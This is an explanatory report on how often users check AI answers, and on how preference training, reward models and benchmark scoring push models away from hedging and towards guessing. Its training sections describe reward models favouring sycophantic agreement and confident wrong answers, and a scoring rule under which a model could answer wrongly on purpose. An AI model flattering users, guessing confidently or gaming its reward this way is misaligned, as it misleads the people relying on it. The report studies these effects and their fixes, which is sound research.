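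A user would need comparable information about all the products. *Just Ask for a Table* found that a short user request for such information defeated sponsored recommendations in 12 models. The test covered the models' answers, not people's choices, and users who don't suspect bias have no particular reason to ask.

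## Records of real conversations and surveys of users

Outside a study, people ask AI systems their own questions, and nobody pays them to read the answers carefully. Researchers can observe some of this use in conversation logs and browsing records, and can survey people about the rest. These three kinds of evidence give very different impressions of how often people check the answers.

### Accepting, checking and challenging in chat logs

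Biswas and Lin combined two collections of conversations. ShareChat contains conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity that users shared publicly between April 2023 and October 2025. WildChat contains ChatGPT conversations that users agreed to submit. The researchers kept only the WildChat conversations in English from the United States up to July 2025.

The 98,007 conversations yielded 489,283 pairs, each made up of an answer and the user's next message. About three quarters of the pairs (368,644) contained a checkable claim or recommendation and a reply that engaged with it. A language model labelled each of these replies as accepting the answer (carrying on), checking it or challenging it. A reply that both asked for a source and offered a correction counted as a challenge.

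Users checked or challenged 28.7% of the checkable answers (30.3% in ShareChat and 25.2% in WildChat). These labels are based only on what users wrote, so a challenged answer may be correct. A user who asks "Are you sure?" is checking the claim only with the system that made it.

The model's labels are also imperfect. One person reviewed 650 of them without seeing the model's choices and agreed with 81% of the "accepting" labels, 89% of the "checking" labels and 92% of the "challenging" labels. If all the wrong "accepting" labels should have been "checking" or "challenging", users would have questioned about 42% of the answers. If the only mistakes were acceptances labelled as "checking" or "challenging", users would have questioned about 26%. Nobody else labelled the same pairs, so it is unclear how often two people would agree.

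The logs also don't show how users reacted to the last answer in each conversation, because no message follows it. The conversations may be unusual too. People might share a chat because the AI was impressive or made a ridiculous mistake, and those who submit their chats for research may be more careful about what they ask.

Conversations varied widely around the average of 28.7%. Among the 18,847 conversations with at least five checkable exchanges, users in the most sceptical tenth questioned at least 71% of the answers. This group included about 14% of conversations about technical help, compared with 5% of those about writing.

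Users who had just challenged an answer challenged the next one 35% of the time, compared with 10% after accepting one. Biswas and Lin shuffled the order of the replies within each conversation to test whether one challenge leads to another. About 18 points of the 25-point gap remained, so most of it comes from differences between conversations. Some users are probably more suspicious than others, and some conversations go badly from the start.

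### Appeals to authority and missing links

Phrases that appeal to an authority, such as "research suggests", appeared in 31.9% of the checkable answers, while only 1.33% contained a web address. Biswas and Lin found these phrases by searching for word patterns, which produced some false matches. In a sample of about 20 matches, 67% were real appeals to authority. Applying that rate to all matches would lower the share to about 21%, still 16 times the share with a web address. Answers that appealed to authority were hardly more likely than others to include an address.

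Users may have seen more sources than the logs contain. Perplexity and Grok save some sources separately from the text of an answer, but the ChatGPT and Gemini records have no equivalent. Even in Perplexity's records, where sources should be easiest to find, about 40% of the answers with citation-like wording had no saved source, though the original screen may have displayed one.

### What users did after a hedge

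Biswas and Lin also tested whether users responded differently to hedged answers. They report a relative risk ratio, which compares how often users check an answer for every time they accept one:

(checks ÷ acceptances for hedged answers) / (checks ÷ acceptances for unhedged answers).

A ratio of 1 means no difference. Hedges had a ratio of 1.10 for checking and 1.04 for challenging, after adjustments for model, topic, answer length and position in the conversation. The example below applies these ratios to invented counts.

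| | 1,000 unhedged answers | 1,000 hedged answers |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 700 | 686 |
| Checked | 140 | 151 |
| Challenged | 160 | 163 |

The ratio of 1.10 for checking amounts to only 11 more checks per 1,000 answers. The plausible range is 1.07 to 1.14 for checking and 1.01 to 1.07 for challenging. With so many conversations, even tiny differences can be statistically clear.

Other features of an answer had stronger associations with users' replies.

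| Feature of the answer | Ratio for checking | Ratio for challenging |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge | 1.10 | 1.04 |
| Appeal to authority | 1.18 | 1.07 |
| Suggestion to verify | 1.23 | 1.24 |
| Disclaimer | 1.47 | 1.67 |
| Web address | 1.73 | 1.86 |
| Refusal | 1.83 | 2.09 |

The figures for web addresses come from a simpler model, because so few answers contained one. These ratios can't establish causes. A web address may give users something to question, but an AI may also provide web addresses mainly to users who have already asked for evidence. The ratios for hedges have the same problem, because the adjustments didn't account for how hard the question was or whether the answer was right.

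Errors in detecting hedges may also have hidden part of the association. In another sample of about 20 matches, only 72% of the phrases that the researchers' method flagged as uncertain actually expressed uncertainty. Counting many unhedged answers as hedged would make the two groups look more alike than they are.

The pattern was stronger in conversations that began with a request for technical help. Hedged answers there had a ratio of 1.08 for checking but 0.86 for challenging, so users questioned them more and disputed them less. When people were seeking information, the ratio was 1.08 for both reactions. Users may dispute hedged technical answers less because someone whose program still crashes can flatly contradict "This will fix it", but not "The driver may be out of date", where it makes more sense to ask how to find out. Biswas and Lin didn't test this explanation.

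Overall, the wording of an answer was a weak predictor of what the user would do next. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, predictions based on all the features of the answers scored 0.55, while those based on the topic, the type of request and the stage of the conversation scored 0.59.

These weak associations don't contradict the medical experiment on hedges, because a chat log would have missed the extra internet searches that participants reported.

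### Clicks on search pages with AI summaries

Browsing records show some behaviour that chat logs miss. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) reports on 900 American adults who installed an app that tracked their browsing. They made 68,879 different Google searches in March 2025, and 18% of them produced an AI summary above or among the usual results.

| What users did next | Page with an AI summary | Page without one |
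|---|---|---|
| Clicked an ordinary search result | 8% | 15% |
| Clicked a link in the summary | 1% | – |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

Some of the difference may come from the kinds of searches people made. Google produced summaries for 60% of searches that began with a question word, but for only 8% of searches of one or two words. Someone who types a company's name probably wants to visit its website, while someone who asks how long to boil an egg may need only a number.

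Pew also had to infer what people saw. It repeated their March searches in April to find out which ones produced a summary, and counted a click when the next address a person visited matched a link on the April page. Google may have shown some people a different page in March.

A later experiment, *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026), avoids both problems. Americans installed a browser extension that recorded their clicks on Google for two weeks in January and February 2026. For a randomly chosen group, the extension also hid the AI summaries and moved the other results up to fill the gap. The main comparison covers 770 people and 70,132 searches, about 42% of which triggered a summary.

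| | Summaries visible | Summaries hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks to other websites per search, when Google produced a summary | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Searches with no such click, when Google produced a summary | 72% | 54% |
| Clicks per search, when the summary was at the top | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| Clicks per search, when the summary was lower down | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Clicks per search, when Google produced no summary | 0.63 | 0.66 |

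The two groups clicked about equally often when a search had no summary to hide, so the gap in the first row is very likely due to the summaries. In a later article for the website ProMarket, Agarwal and Sen give slightly different estimates, with summaries reducing clicks by 39.8% and increasing searches without a click by 34.5%. The effect seems to come from summaries at the top of the page, although where Google places a summary may also depend on the question.

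The people whose summaries disappeared didn't seem to miss them. Over 95% of participants in both groups said they had noticed no change or weren't sure, and the groups were equally satisfied with their searches. People may therefore accept a ready-made answer when one appears without much wanting it. Agarwal and Sen redirected a third group to Google's AI Mode, where a chatbot answers every search. Many of them removed the extension or bypassed it, so some people evidently disliked having a chatbot in place of search results.

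### What a missing click does not prove

Some of the lost clicks would not have been made to check an answer, because people often have to open a page to get an answer when there is no summary. Someone who reads a recipe on a website, for example, isn't verifying anything, and she has one less reason to visit if a summary gives her the oven temperature. She may still lose a chance to notice a mistake, because the full page might say that the temperature is for a fan oven.

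A missing click does not prove that the user trusted the summary. They may have compared it with the snippets below it, recognised the answer, or found the summary so poor that they searched again. In Pew Research Center's data, about two thirds of all searches ended with the user going elsewhere on Google or leaving it without clicking a result. Not checking may also be sensible when little depends on the answer, as the decision rule implies.

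Clicks on a summary's sources are a better measure of checking, although people may open a source just to read more. These clicks were rare in both studies. Pew found them on 1% of visits to pages with a summary. Agarwal and Sen report that about 8% of all clicks were on links in summaries. If they mean all clicks on pages with a summary, that would be about three clicks per 100 searches.

### Checking without distrust

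In *Verification Without Distrust*, Pyae (2026) tested whether people who trust AI most check its answers least, as would be expected if people checked mainly out of distrust. The study surveyed 153 people from technology-oriented online communities. Most were students, and two thirds used chatbots daily. Respondents rated their agreement with statements on a five-point scale.

Only 37% agreed with "I generally trust the chatbot's answers", while 67% agreed with "Before I act on chatbot information, I double-check it". People's trust in chatbots was almost unrelated to how much they said they checked (the correlation was 0.01, with a plausible range from −0.15 to 0.17).

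Pyae concludes that frequent users routinely check answers. One participant wrote that they usually trusted the answers but "always check the response". When asked what they always verified, 68% of participants chose factual content, 52% numbers and 37% creative ideas. These answers are consistent with people deciding what to check partly by the kind of claim, not only by how they feel about the chatbot.

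The evidence that trust and checking are completely independent is weaker. When Pyae removed five people who had given the same response to every statement, the correlation changed to −0.12, with a range from −0.28 to 0.04. That range still includes zero, but it is consistent with a modest tendency for people who trust more to check less. Pyae also measured each attitude with a single statement, which makes a real relationship harder to detect.

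Checking also correlated only weakly with satisfaction (0.21). People who often asked the chatbot to rephrase or improve its answers were more satisfied (0.48), perhaps because they got a better answer, while a successful check usually leaves the answer unchanged. When asked what would let them stop double-checking, participants most often wanted sources. One said nothing would, calling the chatbot "an inherently probabilistic tool."

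### Population surveys

Larger surveys include people who seldom or never use chatbots. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026 for *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). About half used chatbots, and roughly one in four did so daily. According to the full report, 13% used them to get news. More adults expected AI to have a negative effect on them and on society than a positive one. This attitude differs from trust in an answer, since a person who fears AI will take her job may still believe what a chatbot tells her about train times.

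News is also the subject of the Reuters Institute's *Digital news report 2026* (2026), which draws on a YouGov survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. According to the University of Oxford, the share who used chatbots for news each week rose from 7% to 10% in a year. The figures for trust and checking depend heavily on whom they cover:

| Question | Group | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Trust answers from AI chatbots | All respondents | 20% |
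| Trust answers from AI chatbots | Respondents in the UK | 6% |
| Trust news from AI chatbots | People who use them | 44% |
| Always or often click through to the original news source | People who use them | 42% |
| Always or often click through to the original news source | All respondents in 27 markets | 4% |

The general figure for trust comes from iMEdD Lab, a Greek journalism site, and the British figure comes from Press Gazette, a trade publication. Among all respondents, 37% trusted the news in general. They seem to trust chatbots much less than the news, but most of them don't use chatbots for news. People who do are more than twice as likely as the average respondent to trust chatbots. They may use chatbots because they already trusted them, or they may have come to trust them through use.

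The two figures for clicking through, 42% and 4%, are probably the same result with different denominators. If 10% of respondents use chatbots for news and 42% of those click through, that makes 4.2% of all respondents. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, quotes the report's figure of 42% of chatbot users, while The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* puts the 4% next to a figure for active users, as if it applied to them too.

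### Why surveys and records disagree

People report much more checking than the records contain. The table compares the closest measures.

| Source | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pyae | Frequent users who agreed that they double-check before acting | 67% |
| GIJN | Chatbot users who said they always or often click through to news sources | 42% |
| Biswas and Lin | Checkable answers that users questioned in the chat | 29% |
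| Pew Research Center | Visits to pages with an AI summary on which users clicked one of its links | 1% |

The surveys count people, while the records count answers or visits. Suppose 100 people each receive 100 AI answers in a month, and 95 of them check five answers each. In a survey, 95% could truthfully say they sometimes verify AI answers, about the same share as in the survey on confidence cues. The records would show checks of 475 out of 10,000 answers, or less than 5%.

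The questions also cover different situations. Pyae asked about information that people were going to act on, whereas many searches only satisfy passing curiosity. Chatbot users have chosen to consult an AI, but Google also shows its summaries to people who only wanted a list of websites. Pyae's participants were unusually interested in technology, so they may know more than most people about how chatbots fail.

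Users also do much of their checking outside the chat, where logs can't record it. Shoufan and Esmaeil (2026), in *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, asked 63 computer engineering students how they identified false AI answers. Of the 96 relevant comments, 46% described some form of verification. Of these, 70% mentioned an outside check, such as consulting lecture slides or running the code, and 30% mentioned asking the same AI again. Only the repeat questions would appear in a chat log. The figures count comments, not how often students checked answers, but they suggest that logs could miss more checks than they record.

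The remaining comments described signs that made an answer look wrong, such as faulty logic, irrelevant detail or a lack of sources. A student can spot an error this way without opening anything, so records of clicks and chat messages may not show that the student evaluated the answer. These judgements are less reliable than checking the facts, because a false answer can be logical, relevant and well written.

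Finally, people may exaggerate how often they check AI answers. Double-checking sounds responsible, and people may remember the few answers they checked better than the many they didn't. Researchers can't use the conversation records to measure this exaggeration, because the records and the surveys cover different people doing different things.

A better comparison would survey people and then track them. Agarwal and Sen did part of this by asking participants how comfortable they were with AI tools before recording their clicks. They found some evidence that summaries reduced clicks more among people who were more comfortable with AI, so attitudes may affect behaviour more than Pyae's survey suggests. But they didn't ask how often participants checked answers. Blanchard and colleagues recommend recording what people do, such as whether they open sources or revise their answers, because satisfaction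 and confidence are poor evidence that people are relying on AI appropriately.

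## How training on human preferences penalises hedging

People's reactions to hedges also affect a system before its release. Developers pay raters to compare answers, then train the system to write answers like the ones the raters chose. If raters dislike hedges even slightly, this training can remove most of the system's hedges.

### From raters' choices to a changed system

The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has four steps:

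1. The developer takes a base model, which has learned to continue text from a vast collection of documents, and fine-tunes it on examples of good answers.
2. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to each of many prompts, and raters choose the one they prefer.
3. The developer uses these choices to train a reward model, often a copy of the fine-tuned model altered to produce a score instead of text.
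4. The fine-tuned model writes more answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.

Step 3 usually relies on the Bradley–Terry formula, which appears in *RewardUQ* (2026), a study of uncertainty in reward models. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, then

P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

If the two answers have equal scores, the formula gives a 50% chance that raters prefer A. If A scores one point higher, the chance is 73%. Training adjusts the scores so that the formula fits the raters' choices as closely as possible. If raters choose A with probability p, the matching lead for A is ln(p / (1 − p)).

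Suppose raters compare pairs of equally good answers, one hedged and one plain, and choose the hedged one 45% of the time. The hedged answers will then score about 0.20 lower, because ln(0.45 / 0.55) ≈ −0.20.

In step 4, the developer also limits how far the model drifts from its starting point, because unlimited training can produce odd text that happens to score well. Training maximises

average reward − β × drift,

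where drift measures how much the model's probabilities have changed, and β sets the size of the penalty. The ideal solution multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(reward / β), then rescales the results so they add up to 1. The rescaling affects hedged and plain answers equally, so it cancels out of the odds:

new odds of a hedge = old odds × e^(reward gap / β).

With β = 0.1, the multiplier is e^(−2.0), or about 0.13. If the model hedged half of its answers before training, its odds of hedging fall from 1:1 to 0.13:1, so it hedges about 12% of its answers after training. The table shows other values of β.

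| β | Odds multiplied by | Answers hedged after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 45% |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 40% |
| 0.1 | 0.13 | 12% |
| 0.05 | 0.02 | 2% |

When β, the penalty for drift, is 1, the model ends up hedging as often as raters chose hedges. With a smaller penalty, the model can end up rarely hedging even if raters only slightly prefer unhedged answers.

The example assumes that the reward model has learned the raters' choices exactly, that training reaches the ideal solution, and that raters dislike hedges equally on every question. If they preferred a hedge whenever an answer was doubtful, training could teach the model to hedge those answers.

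*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), which analyses this kind of training mathematically, shows that the change is larger when hedged and unhedged answers are both common before training. A model that initially hedged 5% of its answers would hedge 0.7% after training, a drop of about 4 percentage points instead of 38.

The example also gives every hedged answer the same score. In the same analysis, the highest scores count most, because the formula raises e to the power of the reward. Suppose half of the hedged answers scored 0.1 above the plain ones and the other half scored 0.5 below. The average gap would still be −0.20, but the share of hedged answers would rise from 50% to 58%. A small dislike of hedges therefore can have a large effect but does not always have one.

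### What raters chose

*Relying on the Unreliable* checked four datasets used to train a public reward model, including comparisons released by OpenAI and Anthropic, for a bias against hedges. It also counted "strengtheners", expressions of certainty such as "I'm 100% certain".

| | Share of chosen texts | Share of rejected texts |
|---|---|---|
| Contains a hedge | 4.47% | 5.02% |
| Contains a strengthener | 2.72% | 2.95% |

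Both kinds of wording were more common in the texts that raters rejected. In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than strengthened ones. They also slightly preferred plain texts to strengthened ones, so they were biased against expressions of doubt but did not favour strong claims of certainty.

The paper doesn't specify whether "9% less often" is a difference in percentage points or a ratio. If raters chose hedged texts 45.5% of the time and plain ones 54.5%, the share of hedged answers in the worked example would fall from 50% to 14%. If they chose nine hedged texts for every ten plain ones, the share would fall only to about 26%.

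These counts can't show that raters disliked the hedges themselves, because the paired texts also differed in content. A rater may reject a hedged answer because it is vague or wrong.

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions to sound either uncertain or authoritative. Some crowdworkers rated the quality of the texts and others marked errors, while the researchers checked a sample themselves.

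The crowdworkers missed more factual errors in assertive answers. They also thought the uncertain answers contained more factual errors than answers written without special instructions, although the researchers found fewer. Ratings of assertiveness and quality correlated at 0.68. A preference for assertive answers could therefore reward a model for making its mistakes harder to notice.

Yet the uncertain answers were often less useful. The refusal rate rose from 3.5% to 24% when the models had to sound uncertain. When asked for a sloe gin recipe, one model replied that it didn't know much about sloe gin and explained how to make ordinary gin. Hosking and colleagues note that the correlation doesn't show whether assertiveness makes an answer seem better or a good answer seems more assertive.

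In another part of the study, refusing a reasonable request lowered an answer's overall rating more than any other fault, and far more than a factual error. Training on such ratings would teach a model to give a wrong answer rather than none.

Raters usually compare answers without having to act on them. People who have to act on an answer and then find out whether it was right can make good use of hedges. In another experiment in *Relying on the Unreliable*, 25 people answered 50 trivia questions with an AI's help. They gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer and got nothing for choosing to look the answer up. When the AI was confident only about right answers and hedged only wrong ones, participants made the best choice 97% of the time.

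The researchers gave another group five confident wrong answers among the first 20 questions. Although the AI's wording was accurate from then on, these participants made the best choice on only 86% of the remaining questions. So a training process that removes useful hedges may also make people worse at using the ones that remain.

### Agreement with the user

Raters may also reward answers that agree with the user. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to describe 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's data in terms of 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and then used those features to predict which answer raters chose. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, but no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6%. Raters also favoured truthful answers,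 all else being equal.

The researchers also tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the persuasive answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the persuasive answer still scored higher 45% of the time. Bare corrections therefore scored poorly partly because they didn't explain the mistake. A hedge that specifies what is uncertain might likewise score better than "I'm not sure".

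Choosing the answers that this reward model scored highest reduced two of the three kinds of sycophancy the researchers measured, but not the third. Reinforcement learning increased some kinds, but the model was already sycophantic before this training.

Later work also suggests the pressure is modest. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three preference datasets and found that chosen answers were somewhat more validating on average. But ties were common, and the largest differences often arose where agreeing with the user was appropriate.

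### How reward models score hedges

*Relying on the Unreliable* found a much stronger bias against hedges in the reward model it tested than in the raters' choices. The model scored questions about capital cities, each followed by the opening words of an answer. Plain openings averaged 4.03, strengthened ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86.

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap of 5.9 points between plain and hedged openings would mean that raters prefer the plain one more than 99% of the time. Real raters preferred plain texts only slightly. The reward model was trained on whole texts, so its scores may be unreliable for openings such as "I think it's", which don't include an answer.

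Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models with complete answers, including the one from the earlier study and four much stronger ones. They added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to right and wrong answers to questions on mathematics, general knowledge and other subjects. Ideally, a reward model that knows the subject would rank the answers in this order:

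right and plain ≥ right and hedged ≥ wrong and hedged ≥ wrong and plain.

The reward models usually scored a wrong answer higher when it had no hedge. Their accuracy in choosing a right answer over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points when the researchers hedged only the right answer. Training on these scores could lead a system to favour confident wrong answers over hedged right ones.

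Fein and colleagues also tried to remove the bias. A reward model converts each answer into a long list of numbers before scoring it. They averaged these lists separately for hedged and plain answers, and treated the difference between the two averages as the direction representing hedging. They then removed the component along that direction from each new answer's list, without retraining the reward model.

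| Reward model | Accuracy lost when the right answer is hedged, in points | Same, after correction | Wrong exam answers that score higher with a hedge | Same, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa (older) | 9.4 | −3.6 | 38% | 49% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 | −1.5 | 3% | 83% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 | 1.8 | 6% | 70% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 | 0.5 | 28% | 80% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 | 0.8 | 2% | 47% |

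The correction almost eliminated the loss of accuracy, and the reward models' average score on a general test stayed at 70.1%. After the correction, a reward model usually still scored the plain version higher when it could identify the right answer, and usually scored the hedged version higher when it couldn't.

The older model, whose scores for fragments were so extreme, lost the least accuracy when the right answer was hedged, because it was already close to guessing on many questions. The newer models lost more accuracy, which shows that better reward models can still have a strong bias against hedges.

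A similar correction for labels such as "confidence: high" had mixed results. At full strength, it raised the correlation between stated confidence and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 in one model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another, probably because it removed useful information. A half-strength version avoided this loss.

Sycophancy was harder to remove. Even on questions they could otherwise answer, the reward models favoured a user's wrong suggestion between 24% and 63% of the time. The researchers couldn't reduce this without causing other problems, such as less agreement with users who were right.

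### Changing the reward to change the model

Fein and colleagues didn't train any chatbots with their corrected reward models. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) did train chatbots with corrected reward models, focusing on numerical confidence ratings. They first attached a high rating (7 to 10 out of 10) and a low one (0 to 3) to copies of the same answer. The reward models consistently gave a higher score to the copy with the high rating, even when the answer was poor. This doesn't contradict the finding that raters weren't drawn to strong certainty, because a low rating is a kind of hedge and the comparison included no unrated copy.

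To correct the bias, the researchers trained the reward model further on answers that raters had chosen or rejected. It learned to score chosen answers higher when they came with high confidence, and rejected answers higher when they came with low confidence. They then used the reward model to train language models.

The table shows calibration error (the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy) for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that answered without showing its reasoning. "Confidence prompts" means that some training prompts asked the model to rate its confidence.

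| Test | Before RLHF | Standard RLHF | Standard reward model, confidence prompts | Corrected reward model, confidence prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 9.3 | 6.8 | 9.6 | 2.7 |
| Common sense | 20.8 | 17.3 | 22.2 | 12.1 |
| Common misconceptions | 46.1 | 42.5 | 54.8 | 39.9 |
| Professional knowledge | 43.1 | 40.8 | 49.5 | 38.5 |
| Counting objects | 50.5 | 50.8 | 49.7 | 47.9 |
| School mathematics | 86.1 | 88.4 | 89.5 | 83.9 |

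The last two columns are the best test of cause and effect because they differ mainly in the reward model. The corrected reward model led to a lower error on all six tests, so a reward model's bias can make a trained model's stated confidence less accurate.

The table gives less support to the broader claim that RLHF damages calibration. Leng and colleagues write that standard RLHF made calibration worse, but it lowered calibration error on four of these six tests, and on nine of 12 counting those in which Llama showed its reasoning. With another model, Mistral, RLHF raised the error slightly on most tests.

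Calibration can improve even when a model becomes more confident, if its accuracy rises more. When Llama solved mathematics problems step by step, standard RLHF raised its accuracy from 55% to 74%, and its calibration error fell from 44 to 26 points.

The model was also extremely overconfident before RLHF. On the mathematics problems in the table, it got 12% right with a calibration error of 86 points, which implies an average stated confidence of about 98%. Raters' preferences can't have caused this early overconfidence through RLHF.

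The researchers also proposed a correction that leaves the reward model unchanged. The training program removes the confidence rating from an answer, scores what remains and adjusts the score:

new score = score + 2 × (score − recent average) × (confidence − 0.5).

If the recent average score is 0.5, an answer that scores 1 gets 1.4 when the model states 90% confidence and 0.6 when it states 10%. An answer that scores 0 gets −0.4 at 90% confidence and 0.4 at 10%. This method also reduced calibration error without much effect on the models' general performance in conversation.

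Neither correction requires knowing the right answers, so both are easy to use. But both assume that an answer deserves confidence if raters or the reward model scored it highly. If a false answer is persuasive enough to score well, training still rewards the model for sounding sure of it.

### From reward models to the systems people use

*Relying on the Unreliable* reports that base versions of GPT-3 and Llama 2 used more hedges than strengtheners, while their RLHF versions did the opposite. A bias against hedging among raters would produce this pattern, but the developers may have made other changes between versions. Hosking and colleagues found that a Llama 2 model trained with RLHF sounded more assertive than another company's model at the same rated quality. They call this preliminary evidence because the two models differed in other ways.

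None of these studies traces the bias from a company's own raters to its released product. Human raters also aren't the only influence. For example, Anthropic trained Claude 2's reward model partly on an AI's judgements. The experiments by Leng and colleagues show that the mechanism works in small models, but they don't measure how much of the overconfidence in today's chatbots comes from it.

The way models handle hedging may come partly from the text they learn from first. Rathi and colleagues describe an earlier suggestion that models learn misleading associations with certainty from online forums. People often ask questions in confident language, while those who answer tend to hedge. A model trained on such text could learn that hedges often accompany right answers.

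Training without human preferences can also cause overconfidence. For mathematics and other subjects with checkable answers, developers often give a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with a 20% chance of being right then earns 0.2 on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) points out that this encourages models to guess when they are unsure, and many benchmarks do the same. The reward also ignores how confident the model sounds, so a wrong answer gets 0 whether it is stated with certainty or doubt. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026), which proposes a system for making calibrated decisions, predicts that models trained this way will be overconfident.

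Developers may also penalise hedges on purpose. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) describes a method for training models to write image captions. A model could avoid errors by filling its captions with words such as "possibly" and "appears", so the method allows some hedges, depending on the caption's length, and multiplies the reward by about 0.9 for each extra one. Five extra hedges cut the reward by 39%. The penalty prevents evasive captions, but it applies even when the model had reason to be unsure.

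### Training for calibration

A developer can instead reward a model for stating its confidence accurately. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) introduced a method called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), in which the model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. The reward is

R = a − (q − a)²,

where a is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard penalty for inaccurate probabilities. The table shows the rewards for an answer with a 60% chance of being right.

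| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.20 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model gets the highest average reward by stating 60%, its true chance of being right. In general, if that chance is p, the best q is p, which gives an average reward of p². Because p² rises with p, the model also gets more reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

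*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that another common penalty, the logarithmic score, could lead a model to give wrong answers on purpose. An honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn an average of 0.5 for accuracy but lose 0.69 for its uncertainty, for a total of −0.19. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would do better, scoring 0. Under the Brier score, the honest answer would average 0.25, while the deliberately wrong one would still score 0.

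Later methods use the Brier score in other ways. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning as well as in its final answer. *ConfTuner* (2025) fine-tunes a model to choose the confidence level closest to its chance of being right. When the correct option is known in advance, *Narrow Decision Models* trains directly on the scoring rule. This has the same ideal result as reinforcement learning but avoids the randomness of sampling answers.

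This work gives developers rewards that a model maximises by stating its confidence honestly. But the proofs describe an ideal result, and a model calibrated on exam questions may not be calibrated on unfamiliar ones. The methods also train the model to state a number, so developers still have to turn "60%" into wording that readers understand. If they also train the model on raters' choices between answers, the raters could reward it for leaving out the uncertainty again.

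Calibration rewards also need a right answer to compare with the model's confidence. They could teach a chatbot to say how sure it is about the fluoride level in a town's water, but developers still have to rely on people's preferences or their own rules for questions of value, such as whether consent matters more than dental health.

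## How grading rules and product decisions favour a single answer

Developers compare their models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, and most benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know". A model that gives this answer when it is uncertain can therefore score lower than one that guesses. Developers also decide how many answers an interface displays and write rules for how their models should handle doubt and political disagreement.

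### Why guessing never loses

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students taking an exam that deducts nothing for wrong answers. A right answer scores 1, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0, as with the training rewards for mathematics. Guessing therefore never scores worse than abstaining.

The researchers, most of whom worked at OpenAI, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. A model that guessed the birthdays of 3,650 strangers would get about ten right, so an accuracy score would rank it above a model that answered "I don't know" every time. "Sometime in autumn" would have been true of Kalai, but it scores nothing on a test that requires a date.

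Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade answers from 1 to 10, and its instructions may lead the grader to score a fair answer with some false statements higher than an admission of ignorance. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) finds the same problem in four older benchmarks. It adds that changing a benchmark's scoring rules would directly change training only if developers also train on the benchmark.

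Ranking models by accuracy can favour one that guesses over one that abstains. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later version of the argument published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) compare two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained, yet o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy.

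This incentive's effect on the models people use is harder to show. Kalai and colleagues plausibly argue that developers use benchmark scores to choose training data and methods, but they don't document a company rejecting a more cautious model because of its scores. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini despite its slightly lower accuracy.

Grading helps to explain why later training doesn't remove a model's errors, but not where they come from. Kalai and colleagues show mathematically that a model trained to imitate text will make some false statements even if the text contains none. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't learned. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the theory predicts that the model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong before any further training.

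### A penalty for wrong answers

The remedy in the 2025 paper is to choose a confidence threshold t and deduct t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer, while "I don't know" still scores 0. A model with a chance p of being right then expects to score

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t).

This is above 0 only when p is greater than t, so answering pays only when the model's confidence exceeds the threshold.

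Suppose the threshold is 75% and the model's confidence in its answer is 30%. A wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points, so the expected score from answering is 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 points, and the model should abstain. The table gives the expected scores at other thresholds.

| Threshold | Points lost for a wrong answer | Expected score if 30% sure | Expected score if 80% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
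| 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 1 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| 75% | 3 | −1.8 | 0.2 |
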